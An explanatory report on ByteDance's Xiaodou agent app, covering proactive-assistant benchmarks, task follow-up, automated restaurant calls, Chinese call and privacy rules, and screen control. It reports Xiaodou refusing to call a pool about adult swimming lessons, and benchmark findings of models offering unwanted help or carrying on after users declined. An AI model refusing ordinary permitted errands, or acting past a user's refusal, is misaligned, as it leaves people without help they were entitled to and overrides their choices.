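In most of the tests, assistants speak up too readily. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on ProactiveBench, a collection of activity records from coding, writing and daily life. GPT-4o missed only about 2% of the chances to help, but 52% of its suggestions were unwanted. The researchers' own system missed about 1%, and 23% of its suggestions were unwanted.

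Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, tested much newer models and had 20 people judge 8,000 of their responses. The models worked for 50 fictional people with email, calendars, chats, files and payment records, and silence counted as correct when nothing needed raising. These are the results for five of the ten models, as shares of all responses:

| Model | Acceptable | Stayed silent | Silent when help was due | Too early | Too late |
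| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9% | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.6% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 24.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 26.3% | 9.4% |

The two best models stayed silent in nearly a third of cases, and the judges agreed with most of those decisions. The other three almost always spoke, so they rarely missed a case where help was due. Across all ten models, 61% of the rejected responses came too early or went further than the situation justified. Xiaodou's reminder about the images came too late, which is a rarer kind of mistake.

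Reading the underlying records seemed to help. The judges accepted 59% of reminders when the model had opened a relevant file or database record, and 41% when it hadn't. Part of this gap may reflect differences between the models, but about 9 points remained after the researchers controlled for the model and the situation. The Feishu case shows that reading isn't always enough, because Xiaodou had evidently read the document in detail. The researchers also invented the situations and judged each response separately, so the scores don't account for the irritation that builds up over weeks of messages.

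Tests on phones gave similar results. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave models records of a simulated user's habits and 64 situations in which to act, ask or do nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly handled 84% of the easy situations and 53% of the hard ones. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro correctly handled 62.5% of each, but Xiaodou could do better or worse because an app adds its own instructions and checks around a model. Of Sonnet's failures, 60% were unwarranted interventions, 20% were failures to act, and 5% involved carrying on after the user had declined.

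In *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used long-term phone records from 82 real users to test systems on 315 moments. Suggesting a routine, such as ordering the usual coffee, was right in 215 of them, and staying silent was right in the other 100. Systems that searched the history for related records often did no better than suggesting something every time. A search for a person's habits finds their coffee orders equally well at breakfast and on the way home, so finding them doesn't show that it's time to suggest a coffee.

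The researchers' alternative suggests a routine only if the user has repeated it often enough, in the same setting and at a similar time of day. The table below gives approximate rates derived from their published scores for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The last two columns apply the values from the rule above, generously assuming that every well-timed suggestion was also the right one.

| Method | Missed suggestions | Spoke when silence was right | Total value if *b* = 3, *c* = 1 | Total value if *b* = 3, *c* = 6 |
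| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always suggest | 0% | 100% | 545 | 45 |
| Best existing memory method | 12% | 71% | 497 | 142 |
| The researchers' method | 20% | 36% | 480 | 300 |

An assistant that always makes a suggestion does best if people barely mind useless ones, because about two thirds of the moments called for a suggestion, but the more cautious method is far better if people mind them a lot. Choosing the best assistant therefore requires some idea of how much people mind being interrupted, as well as an accuracy score.

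### Studies with real users

Studies of people at work suggest that how disruptive an interruption is depends heavily on its timing. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming tool that made 229 unprompted suggestions about code quality to 15 professional developers over five days. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that appeared just after they had committed their changes (saved a completed piece of work), but dismissed 62% of those that appeared after they had turned down an edit by the AI. They took 45 seconds to make sense of well-timed suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for answers they had requested.

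*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an earlier study of support for care and wellbeing, in which 18 people used an assistant for two weeks. They accepted the same suggestions three times as often when they considered the moment appropriate, such as after they had expressed frustration, as when they were in the middle of a task. The comparison is slightly circular, since people may call a moment appropriate because they welcomed the suggestion. The paper also reports a drawback of frequent help. In a study of 24 developers, some began waiting for the AI instead of trying to solve problems themselves.

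These studies involved small groups doing particular kinds of work, and a reminder about a missed parcel differs from a tip about code quality. Xiaodou's parcel reminder interrupted Tech Fox's reviewer just as they were starting to write, which is a poor time according to these studies, but the reviewer was still delighted to get it.

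## How Xiaodou carries out and follows up tasks

According to ByteDance's statement in Ziniu News, Xiaodou keeps working in the background on a task the user has given it, then either reminds the user on time or handles the task itself. Phoenix Tech's news report lists ByteDance's six areas of use: finding information, calendars and to-do lists, local services, shopping and after-sales service, health reminders, and office work. ByteDance's own description is the only evidence that after-sales service includes returning or exchanging goods. ifanr adds that if users connect Feishu, Xiaodou can help arrange meetings, tidy documents and send messages.

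### From instruction to result

ByteDance hasn't published a technical account of how Xiaodou carries out a task. Most agents run a language model in a loop. The model reads the request and picks a tool, such as a search or a command that creates a document. Other software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next tool, until the model signals that the job is finished. Xiaodou very probably works this way. The table shows the steps its tasks seem to go through and how strong the evidence is for each.

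| Step | Example | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarify the request | Asking for the exact product and target price before watching a price | ifanr's reviewer saw it |
| Choose tools | Reading from Douyin and writing to Feishu | Inferred from the results |
| Work in the background | Results arriving while the user discusses something else | Phoenix Tech's reviewer saw it |
| Ask for confirmation | Checking with the user before ordering cat food | ByteDance's video |
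| Deliver | Sending a table and a summary to the chat | Phoenix Tech's reviewer saw it |
| Schedule the next step | Planning a report for every Monday | ifanr's reviewer saw the plan, but no report |

Simple tasks skip most of this. Tech Fox's reviewer set a reminder to go to bed early with one tap, for instance.

Clarifying the request matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. People usually notice within seconds that a chatbot has misunderstood them, but an agent could track the wrong product's price for weeks before anyone found out.

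The user doesn't always have to confirm a task just before Xiaodou carries it out. In one scene of the company's video, the user asks Xiaodou to send out the final version of some materials by 4 pm. Xiaodou reminds the user and then sends the materials on time. Ziniu News mentions no second confirmation, so the original instruction seems to count as permission. This is convenient, but "the final version" could easily match several files in a messy folder, and the user can't take back a document once the recipient has opened it. The reminder would be a useful safeguard if it named the file and the recipient.

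### The cat-food example

ByteDance's cat-food demonstration runs from estimating when the food will run out to ordering more. The company gave no quantities, so the numbers here are invented. A cat that eats 60 g a day would finish a 2 kg bag in about 33 days (2,000 / 60). If Xiaodou offers to restock on day 28, about five days' food is left, enough time for the user to agree and for a parcel to arrive.

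Xiaodou can't see how much the cat eats, so the reminder's timing depends on its estimate of daily use. If the cat actually eats 80 g a day, the bag is empty on day 25 and the reminder comes three days too late.

| Actual daily use | Bag lasts | Food left on day 28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 g | 40 days | 12 days |
| 60 g | 33 days | 5 days |
| 70 g | 29 days | Less than 1 day |
| 80 g | 25 days | None for the past 3 days |

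If the bag holds *S* grams, the user orders on day *t* and delivery takes *d* days, the new food arrives in time as long as daily use is no more than

*S* / (*t* + *d*).

If the order is placed on day 28 and delivery takes two days, the limit is 2,000 / 30, or about 67 g. An estimate that is only 7 g too low can therefore leave no margin. Asking on day 21 would raise the limit to 87 g, but an extra bag would be in the cupboard for longer.

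The user confirms after the estimate and before the order. If the estimate is wrong, the user can decline after one unnecessary message, instead of paying for the order and perhaps having to return it. The user may also know something the estimate leaves out, such as that the vet has just changed the cat's diet. ByteDance doesn't specify in its statement which details, such as the seller and the price, the user sees before agreeing.

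If Xiaodou's monthly reminder comes every 30 days, a cat that eats 60 g a day will get through 1.8 kg of each 2 kg bag between reminders, leaving the owner with a spare bag after ten months. At 80 g a day, the owner will be 400 g short each time. An assistant could adjust the schedule when the user mentions that a bag has run out. If the last one ran out on day 25, the cat ate an average of 80 g a day (2,000 g / 25), so the next reminder should come earlier. The video doesn't show whether Xiaodou makes such corrections.

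### Reminders, price watches and ticket watches

The cat-food reminder is a small standing task. In its review, ifanr connects such tasks with prospective memory, psychologists' term for remembering to do something later or when a certain condition arises. Unfinished errands take up attention, and handing them to an assistant lets people stop thinking about them for a while.

A timed reminder is the simplest kind of task, and an ordinary phone alarm could do nearly the same job. The user sets the reminder with one sentence and can change or pause it later. The early-bedtime reminder that Tech Fox's reviewer accepted went onto the task page under "in progress".

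A watch waits for an event rather than a set time. When ifanr's reviewer asked Xiaodou to watch for a price drop on Douyin, it first asked for the product, the specification and the target price. These details help prevent false alarms. For example, a shop might advertise a mouse "from 179 yuan" when that price applies only to the wired version. Without the specification, the watch would wrongly alert someone who wanted the wireless version for under 200 yuan.

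Tech Fox's reviewer was also waiting for a good price on a mouse, but found that price watching worked only in Douyin's own shop. Xiaodou wouldn't detect a lower price elsewhere, so a user who gets no alert can't conclude that there is no better offer. This limit favours ByteDance's shop even if the price watch works perfectly. The reviewer hoped that price watching would eventually cover every shopping platform.

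Xiaodou's chance of catching a short discount also depends on how often it checks. If it checks every *k* hours, it has an *h* / *k* chance of catching a discount that lasts *h* hours, as long as *h* is less than *k*. With a check every six hours, for example, it has a one in three chance of noticing a two-hour sale. Users can change the interval, but ByteDance hasn't published the minimum.

Watching for concert tickets requires more judgement than watching a price. An alarm can remind someone to look for tickets, as ifanr's reviewer points out, but Xiaodou can follow the news and send a message when the organisers announce a new date or the start of sales. To do this well, it has to recognise whether an announcement is for the right artist and city, and whether it is official or a rumour. The review describes only a notification, so the user would still have to buy the ticket.

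When a user gets no alert from a task that watches for something, such as a price drop, it may not have happened yet, or the task may have stopped working. The task's card should help, but a user who keeps opening it to check is still thinking about the errand.

### Long-term goals

For a long-term goal, Xiaodou has to work out what the user should do along the way. ifanr's reviewer wanted better sleeping habits and asked for a health plan. Xiaodou asked several multiple-choice questions, and the two settled on these terms:

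- asleep by 11:30 pm
- up at around 7:30 am
- exercise at least three times a week
- a health report every Monday at 9 am

The plan then appeared on the task page, and the reviewer could change it later by talking to Xiaodou.

This is more useful than a vague resolution to sleep better because each item is specific enough to check. But without a health app or wristband, Xiaodou had to rely on the reviewer's daily briefings for the data.

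People tend to skip such briefings when things go badly. Suppose the reviewer gets to bed on time three nights out of seven, and reports all three but only one of the four late nights. Xiaodou would have a record of three good nights out of four, or 75%, when the true figure is 43%. A good weekly report would state how many nights were missing instead of calculating a percentage from the rest. Apple's health data would fill most of these gaps for someone who wears a watch to bed.

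ByteDance's own example is losing 8 kg in three months, which according to Ziniu News Xiaodou breaks down into a daily calorie record and step reminders. A common rule of thumb equates a kilogram of body fat with about 7,700 kilocalories. On that basis, the goal requires a daily shortfall of

8 × 7,700 / 91 ≈ 680 kilocalories.

That is a lot to ask of many people, and the rule is only approximate because weight loss usually slows. If the user has lost 1.5 kg after 30 days, spreading the remaining 6.5 kg over the remaining 61 days requires a shortfall of about 820 kilocalories a day, so the plan becomes stricter just when the user is struggling with it. A sensible human coach would probably move the deadline. ByteDance hasn't said whether Xiaodou would do this, or whether it asks about the user's weight and health before accepting such a goal.

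### Archiving 24 Douyin videos

The most demanding job in the reviews is a cross-app test by Phoenix Tech's reviewer, who asked Xiaodou to put videos they had recently saved or watched on Douyin into a Feishu table, and to summarise their Feishu research on personal agents.

After ten-odd minutes, Xiaodou returned a table with 24 records and a file with the summary. It said the table also included a keyword board and a dashboard with an overview of the data. Before Xiaodou, the reviewer would have switched between the two apps, copying links, noting authors, titles and engagement figures, and then sorting the videos. At two minutes a video, the table alone would have taken about 48 minutes.

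Xiaodou can read from one ByteDance app, write to another and return finished files, which many assistants can't do with Chinese apps. It's less clear how good the files were, because the reviewer attributes the description of the dashboards to Xiaodou and doesn't report checking the records against Douyin or the summary against the original research.

Xiaodou's table of 24 videos may be incomplete. By Xiaodou's count, the reviewer had watched more than 20 videos about a single Douyin event in two days. Anyone who watches that much has probably seen far more than 24 videos recently, so Xiaodou must have limited or selected what it listed, and the review doesn't explain how. A missing video is harder to spot than a wrong title, because nothing in the table shows that it's missing.

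The titles and links presumably came straight from Douyin, so they are likely to be right. The categories, keywords and research summary depend on the model's judgement, and the summary could leave out an important finding and still read well.

Checking only a few rows can easily miss mistakes. If 3 of the 24 rows contain a mistake, checking five rows at random finds at least one of the three only about 52% of the time. This hardly matters for an archive of videos, since the user can fix mistakes as they come up, but it would matter much more for a table of invoices.

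### Keeping track of several tasks

The same test exposed a problem with the app's design. While Xiaodou was summarising the research and archiving the videos, Phoenix Tech's reviewer kept asking it questions, such as how its memory worked and how it could analyse their Douyin account. All the answers and finished files appeared in one conversation. Sometimes a file arrived after the reviewer had moved on to another subject, and they later had to scroll up to find it.

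When the reviewer asked whether a new task would interrupt an earlier one, Xiaodou replied that tasks already in the background run independently and in parallel. It said it may handle a new message in the conversation first, then resume the earlier work. This is Xiaodou's own account, but it fits what the reviewer experienced.

The separate task page only partly solves the problem. The reviewer found that long-running tasks, one-off research, passing ideas and reusable files don't all appear there. The reviewer knew that Xiaodou had done a lot but still had trouble finding the item they wanted.

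A phone screen makes this worse. The reviewer found that each page held little information and that the floating Doubao character sometimes covered the text. Long answers took a lot of scrolling, and the Feishu table was awkward to read on a phone. The reviewer would have preferred short cards and summaries on the phone, with the full table in Feishu for later work on a computer.

When the reviewer complained, Xiaodou suggested specifying the format of each result in advance, keeping long-term tasks separate from casual discussion, and labelling and clearing out old records. These are sensible office practices, but the reviewer had expected Xiaodou to manage their work and wondered why they now needed a system for supervising the assistant.

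Most of this looks fixable without a better model. The reviewer proposed keeping the chat for instructions and organising progress, results, long-term goals and confirmation requests more clearly elsewhere. The confirmation requests seem the most urgent. If Xiaodou asks whether to order cat food and a research summary then pushes the question out of view, the order isn't placed until the user happens to scroll up. In the example with 60 g a day, the cat would run out of food within a few days.

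### The underlying model and benchmark results

ByteDance hasn't named the model behind Xiaodou, and no one has published a benchmark score for the app. The closest evidence of how well it finishes tasks is for Seed 2.0 Pro, a ByteDance model that Xiaodou may or may not use. *doubao-seed-2.0-pro* (2026), a page on an individual developer's leaderboard, gives April results for 102 tasks, each of which the model attempted three times in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The model passed 48 under the leaderboard's strict standard.

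The page also reports how consistent the model was. The last column below shows the results expected if every attempt at every task had the same independent 50.2% chance of success.

| Measure | Actual result | If every attempt were a separate gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed on a single attempt | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Passed at least once in three attempts | 57.5% | 88% |
| Passed all three attempts | 41.6% | 13% |

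The results are much more consistent than chance would produce. The model could do some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever, so repeating a failed request would seldom have helped. This is fairly encouraging for standing tasks, because a job that worked once would usually work again, though not quite reliably enough to run unchecked. After a successful attempt, the other two also succeeded about 83% of the time (41.6 divided by 50.2), so at least one of them failed in roughly one case in six.

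Of the skills scored separately on the leaderboard, the model did best at recovering from errors (73.8 out of 100) and worst at synthesis (57.4), which presumably means combining material into a result. If Xiaodou has a similar weakness, its research summaries need more checking than its tables.

These tasks differ from Xiaodou's. One concerns approval for a software release, which has little in common with buying cat food. Runs averaged 91 seconds, compared with more than ten minutes for Phoenix Tech's two jobs, and longer jobs give an agent more chances to go wrong. Models have also improved a lot since April, and ByteDance may well have given Xiaodou a newer one. KnowU-Bench, which also tested Seed 2.0 Pro, instead measured whether a model acts at the right times.

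The leaderboard also gives a rough idea of what such work costs. The whole test cost $17.84, or about 6 cents per attempt if the total covers all three rounds. An agent that made one such attempt every hour would cost about $42 a month, several times the price of Xiaodou's 68-yuan plan. A price watch therefore presumably uses ordinary software to compare prices and calls the model only when something changes.

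## How Xiaodou telephones businesses

Xiaodou can telephone businesses when an errand depends on information that no app can supply, such as whether a small restaurant has a free table tonight. ifanr's reviewer points out that an assistant usually just lists restaurants and leaves the user to call them.

### A call from start to finish

1. The user names a business or describes an errand, and says what they want to know or arrange.
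2. Xiaodou checks whether it may call about this kind of errand, and verifies the business.
3. It places the call from ByteDance's side, without using the user's own phone.
4. A synthetic voice announces that Doubao is calling, that AI generates the speech and that the call will be recorded.
5. Xiaodou confirms that it has reached the right business, asks its questions and responds to the answers.
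6. The user gets a recording, a transcript and a summary.

These steps are based on what reviewers saw. Tech Fox is the source for where the call comes from, but it doesn't mention what number the restaurant sees. If the restaurant later has to change a booking, calling that number might not reach the customer, and no reviewer reports whether Xiaodou gives the restaurant the user's own number.

The recording is an important safeguard, because the user can check the summary by listening for a minute.

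### Which calls it will make

According to the company statement in Ziniu News, Xiaodou calls only restaurants, hotels, shops and similar everyday services, and it doesn't call private or overseas numbers. In ByteDance's demonstration video, Xiaodou asks a restaurant whether it has a table for four and what the meal and parking cost. ifanr's review adds parcel collection, repairs, cleaning and travel bookings to the permitted uses, and reports that users can't type in a number to call.

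Whether Xiaodou will make a call depends on the errand as well as the type of business. Phoenix Tech's reviewer asked Xiaodou to call a nearby swimming pool about the price and timetable of adult lessons. Xiaodou refused, saying that enquiries about skills courses, enrolment and course comparisons were excluded. ByteDance hasn't published a full list of exclusions, so users have to discover them by asking.

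Users cannot type in a phone number for Xiaodou to call. This makes it harder to use Xiaodou to pester someone, which may be why ByteDance imposed the rule. It also means that a user who gets a plumber's number from a neighbour cannot have Xiaodou call it unless Xiaodou can find the business itself.

### The published tests

The three reviews describe five requests, and two news reports add one each. In *“小豆”公测、千问Go对标竞速*, written for National Business Daily, Li Yutong (李宇彤, 2026) tested Xiaodou alongside Qianwen Go, a personal agent from Alibaba that opened its own calling service on 25 November. *两个AI打电话“唠嗑订海底捞”火上热搜* (2026), in the Hangzhou newspaper Dushi Kuaibao (都市快报), described a technology blogger's call to the hotpot chain Haidilao. The call became a trending topic because another AI answered.

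| Tester | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ifanr | Ask a restaurant for a table for two or three at 6 pm | Learned in about 54 seconds that no booking was needed |
| Phoenix Tech | Ask a pool about adult swimming lessons | Xiaodou refused to call |
| Phoenix Tech | Ask a restaurant whether it takes phone bookings for two | The restaurant hung up just after the greetings |
| Tech Fox | Ask a restaurant whether to book and whether it accepts vouchers | The restaurant hung up on realising the caller was AI |
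| Tech Fox | Try a second restaurant | Someone picked up but said nothing |
| Li Yutong | Ask a restaurant how many tables are waiting | Xiaodou completed the enquiry |
| Blogger | Book a table for five at Haidilao at 6 pm | The two AIs agreed a booking |

Xiaodou made calls for four of the five requests in the reviews and got one answer. Four calls are too few to establish a success rate of 25%, because this result fits a fairly good service about as well as a nearly useless one. If Xiaodou normally got an answer 60% of the time, it would still get one or none in four calls about 18% of the time. If it normally got an answer only 5% of the time, it would get at least one in four calls about 19% of the time.

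Including the other two calls, three of the six succeeded, but the Haidilao call is known only because it was so unusual. A blogger would have had much less reason to post about a call that ended in silence. All six calls went to restaurants, so there is no evidence of how hotels or repair firms respond.

The successful calls do show that Xiaodou can handle a short conversation. Li Yutong wanted to know only how many tables were waiting, but Xiaodou also asked how long the wait would be. When Haidilao's system kept asking whether the party wanted a private room or the main hall, Xiaodou said either was fine and asked it to check for space first.

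Li Yutong found that a call through Xiaodou took about as long as looking up the number and calling directly, so the benefit is mostly that the user can do something else in the meantime. After a failed call, Xiaodou reports what happened and supplies the number, as it did for Tech Fox's reviewer. The user then has to call the restaurant themselves, even if it has already hung up on Xiaodou.

### What the calls cost businesses

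A customer would naturally want an assistant to phone ten restaurants, compare their answers and pick one. Phoenix Tech's reviewer points out that the other nine would spend staff time on the call without getting an order.

Suppose a restaurant takes 20 telephone bookings in an evening, and each call lasts 54 seconds, as ifanr's did. If every customer rings only the restaurant they choose, the calls take 18 minutes. If every customer's assistant rings ten restaurants and chooses one, an average restaurant answers 200 calls for the same 20 bookings. Those calls take three hours, including 2 hours and 42 minutes on calls that don't lead to a booking.

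Few people would bother to phone ten restaurants themselves, because each call takes as much of their time as the restaurant's. When an AI makes the calls, the customer no longer spends that time, but each restaurant still does.

If half of all restaurants have a table, calling one at a time and stopping at the first suitable answer would take two calls on average instead of ten. This approach is less useful for comparing prices, which ifanr's review presents as one of the attractions of the service. None of the reviewers asked Xiaodou to call a batch of restaurants, so it is unclear whether ByteDance limits such batches.

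Staff also have good reasons to distrust the caller. Phoenix Tech's reviewer notes that many people assume an unfamiliar machine voice is marketing or even fraud, and that a business can't easily tell whether it is calling for a real customer. In the reviewer's own test, Xiaodou was to ask about bookings without making one, so the restaurant that hung up lost no customer that evening.

The order of the conversation may make this worse. In the Phoenix Tech call, Xiaodou announced that its voice was AI and that the call was being recorded, exchanged greetings and then tried to confirm the restaurant's name. The employee hung up before hearing why it was calling. More people might stay on the line if Xiaodou said right after the announcement that a customer wants a table for two. ByteDance could easily test this.

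### Answering machines and booking systems

Haidilao avoids much of the cost by having software answer the phone. Xingyu (星语智能), a Hangzhou company, handles the booking lines of more than 600 Haidilao restaurants, according to Dushi Kuaibao. Xingyu's chief executive told the newspaper that its systems already get frequent calls from other companies' AIs, for example to check whether a shop is open. She argued that AI callers can be easier to deal with than people because they have a clear request and stay on the subject. She sells such systems, but her argument is plausible for bookings, where the two sides only need to agree on a few details.

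A phone call is still a roundabout way for two computers to exchange a time and a number of guests. Each has to turn its messages into speech, which the other has to convert back into data and could mishear. Phoenix Tech's reviewer thinks direct links to booking, stock and service systems would be easier to expand. A link could return the free tables at ten restaurants without taking up anyone's time.

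An assistant can link to a business only if the business keeps its information in a system and gives the assistant access. A family restaurant with a paper diary has nothing to connect to. ifanr's reviewer lists other matters that people still settle by phone, such as whether a hotel accepts pets, whether a shop has an item in stock, and various requests to airlines. The assistant should probably use a booking system where there is one and telephone only when there isn't, which would also reduce unwanted calls.

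### Google Duplex and the human callers at Meta

Google demonstrated automated calls to businesses in 2018 with Duplex, which rang restaurants and hair salons in a voice with natural hesitations. Critics objected that the people answering couldn't tell they were talking to a machine, and Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. In 2019 The New York Times reported that human callers started about a quarter of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15% of the rest. Google's Gemini assistant can now wait on hold, work through phone menus and talk to businesses, according to *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026).

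Meta also turned to human callers for its AI agent, Muse, as Katie Paul of Reuters reported on 22 September 2026 in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, which KSL carried in full. Meta's employees had tested Muse's calls since August, and some businesses refused to talk to it. One employee wrote that an insurance company kept hanging up when it heard the caller was AI. In mid-September, Meta let Muse pass requests to human contractors and turned on this feature for half of its employees.

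Koebler (2026) published further internal posts the same day in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*. One tester learned only after the call that a person had made it, and worried about the information they had shared thinking only an AI would see it. Meta assured staff that the contractors had been trained to protect data, but an employee replied that training was not a security mechanism.

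Another employee had asked Muse to negotiate an internet bill and learned from the transcript that the contractor had made a racist remark. According to Reuters, a Meta vice president apologised, admitted that the test should have started with proper disclosures and wrote that the company had withdrawn the feature for now. A Meta spokesperson said that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that the test was meant to gather feedback before a public release. Both reports are based on internal posts that the journalists saw, and Meta didn't deny the test. Neither report establishes that contractors made calls for ordinary users.

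The most informative detail for Xiaodou is the vice president's statement that human callers had raised the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests, compared with an unspecified "lower percentage" for AI. If these figures are representative, most businesses answer the phone and can help, so most failed AI calls fail because of the caller. The figures don't separate calls that the AI handled badly from calls where staff refused to speak to it. Reuters doesn't say how many calls were made or how success was defined.

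Keverenge reports that Meta released calling to all paying Muse subscribers in the United States in November, at prices from $20 a month. Dushi Kuaibao says these calls are now made entirely by AI, but cites no statement from Meta. There is no report of people making Xiaodou's calls, and its opening notice would be untrue if they did.

### Chinese rules on automated calls

Li Yutong describes the announcements by Xiaodou and Qianwen Go as compliance notices but does not name any rule they comply with. Several Chinese rules seem relevant, though none was written specifically for an assistant that phones a restaurant for a customer.

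The clearest rules concern the voice. China's provisions on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require providers to label synthetic speech conspicuously if it could mislead the public. This very probably covers a realistic voice on the telephone. Under labelling measures that took effect in September 2025, the label can be a spoken notice or a sound signal at the start, at the end or at a suitable point in between.

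Xiaodou gives its notice before the conversation, so it easily meets this requirement. Qianwen Go gave its notice only near the end of Li Yutong's call. The wording of the measures appears to allow this, but that rule suits a recorded clip better than a live call. On a live call, the employee would have answered every question before learning who was asking.

Recording the call is a separate issue, because China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires companies to inform people before collecting their personal data, and the recorded voice of an identifiable employee probably counts. It therefore makes sense to give notice of the recording at the start of the call, even if the labelling measures would allow a later notice. It is less clear whether an employee who keeps talking has consented to the recording, since the law requires consent to be voluntary and explicit. ByteDance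 might also rely on a legal ground other than consent, but it hasn't said which one it uses.

The rules on marketing calls probably don't apply to Xiaodou's calls. China's Advertising Law prohibits sending people advertisements electronically unless they have agreed to or asked for them, and a customer's question about a table isn't an advertisement, even when a machine asks it. The law therefore gives little protection to a restaurant that gets 200 genuine enquiries in an evening.

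## Permissions, privacy and security

Phoenix Tech's reviewer only had to connect a Feishu work account to get the reminder about a finished project. According to Phoenix Tech's news report, ByteDance says Xiaodou works within the user's explicit instructions and authorisation. This only helps if users know what they have authorised, because connecting an account can cover three different permissions: reading data, keeping it and acting with it.

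| Permission | Example in Feishu | Can the user undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read | Opening a project document | Disconnecting Feishu should stop further reading |
| Keep | Remembering that the user is researching AI videos | Only by finding the memory and correcting or deleting it |
| Act | Sending a colleague a message | Usually not, once the colleague has read it |

None of the reviews describes separate switches for abilities such as searching Feishu and sending messages. Someone who wants Xiaodou to search Feishu but never send messages may have to tell it so in the chat, and a language model can fail to follow that instruction. An ordinary software switch would be much more reliable.

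### What users can't easily find out

Xiaodou almost certainly has a privacy policy and a user agreement. Apple, for instance, requires every app in its store to link to a privacy policy. But neither document is easy to find outside the app, and the launch reports and reviews don't describe their contents. That leaves several questions open:

- Does Xiaodou keep text messages and health readings on the phone or on ByteDance's servers, and for how long?
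- Does ByteDance train models on what Xiaodou reads, and can users refuse?
- Can Douyin use what Xiaodou learns, for example to choose advertisements?
- If a user disconnects an app, does Xiaodou also delete what it remembers from that app?
- What does the user see before a payment, is there a spending limit, and who bears the loss if Xiaodou orders the wrong thing?

The only evidence of how Xiaodou handles payments is ByteDance's cat-food video, in which the user confirms the order. The video doesn't establish whether every purchase needs confirmation or whether the user also has to enter a password.

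Documents for ByteDance's other products are a poor substitute for Xiaodou's own. Hu (2024), in *Doubao expands behavioral data collection and establishes minimum age*, recorded that the Doubao chatbot's March 2024 policy covered conversations and search text, with a promise to keep personal data only as long as the service needed it. That could be a fairly short time for a chatbot, but an assistant whose main selling point is its memory could need the data for as long as the account exists.

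### Chinese privacy law in three cases

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats some data as sensitive, including medical and health data, financial accounts and records of a person's movements. A company may handle such data only if it has a specific purpose and a real need. If it relies on consent, it must ask for that consent separately, not as part of a general agreement. It must also explain why it needs the data and how using it affects the person.

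The sleep readings Xiaodou took from Tech Fox's reviewer very probably count as health data. Connecting Apple's health app is a deliberate step, so it could serve as separate consent to sleep advice if the screen explained that use clearly. It would be much harder to argue that the same step was consent for ByteDance to use records of poor sleep to sell mattresses on Douyin. Location is less clear-cut, because looking up one position to find a nearby restaurant reveals little, but months of positions show where someone lives and works and which hospital they visit.

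Text messages and contacts raise a different problem because much of the information in them is about other people. Suppose a friend texts a Xiaodou user that she is pregnant. The friend may never have heard of Xiaodou, but the app can now read health data about her. The law exempts individuals who handle data for personal or family affairs, which covers the user but very likely not ByteDance. ByteDance can't treat the user's consent as the friend's. The law also lets companies handle data needed for a contract with the person concerned, but the friend has no contract with ByteDance. ByteDance might argue that it only handles the messages for the user, as an email provider does. This argument is stronger for a parcel reminder that Xiaodou immediately deletes than for a lasting memory about the friend.

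The inbox often holds login and payment codes as well. The reviews don't mention whether Xiaodou filters these out before the messages reach its model.

In the third case, an employee connects a work account, as Phoenix Tech's reviewer did. A company's Feishu drive can hold customer lists, colleagues' personal data and trade secrets, and an employee's consent isn't enough to share them. ByteDance runs Feishu, so it already stores these documents, but only as the employer's supplier. Letting a consumer app read them for one employee's benefit is a new purpose, which the employer may not have agreed to. The review doesn't mention whether an administrator had to approve the connection. Employees with confidential files would be wise to ask before connecting, because they could break their contracts even if ByteDance does nothing wrong.

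The law also lets people withdraw consent, after which a company normally has to delete their data. That probably includes inferences such as "the user sleeps badly", because the law defines personal information as any information about an identifiable person. A company can't refuse a service because someone withholds data that the service doesn't need, so Xiaodou shouldn't stop chatting with a user who won't connect text messages. A company also needs a person's separate consent to pass their data to another company that will use it for its own purposes. This could apply to transfers within ByteDance, because the developer on Xiaodou's App Store page, Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology, is not the company that operates Douyin.

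China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to have consent or another legal basis for training on personal information. Users would have to check the terms in the app to see whether ByteDance asks for that consent for Xiaodou.

### Screen control and the Doubao phone

In all these cases, Xiaodou gets its data through a connector, but screen control doesn't need one. The software reads the display, works out which button to press and simulates a tap, so it can operate an app even if the app's maker hasn't given it access.

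ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on 1 December 2025 on the Nubia M153, a phone from the Chinese manufacturer ZTE. The assistant could book tickets, compare prices and place orders across apps, but it needed permission from the phone maker, according to Caixin's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* (2025). 虎嗅网's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026), a hostile opinion column, identifies the permission as INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software insert taps into other apps as if the user had made them. Android normally reserves this permission for system software.

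Other apps reacted within days. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) reported in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* that WeChat warned people who used the assistant in it about an abnormal login environment, then logged them out. Two major banking apps were also reported to be blocking the assistant. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, adds Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay to the list. It also describes a viral video in which a user found their bank balance visible.

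The apps had a plausible security reason, since fraudsters also use software that reads screens and simulates taps, and a bank's app can't easily distinguish it from a legitimate assistant. They also had a commercial reason, because an assistant that orders on the user's behalf draws the user's attention, and the data that comes with it, away from the apps.

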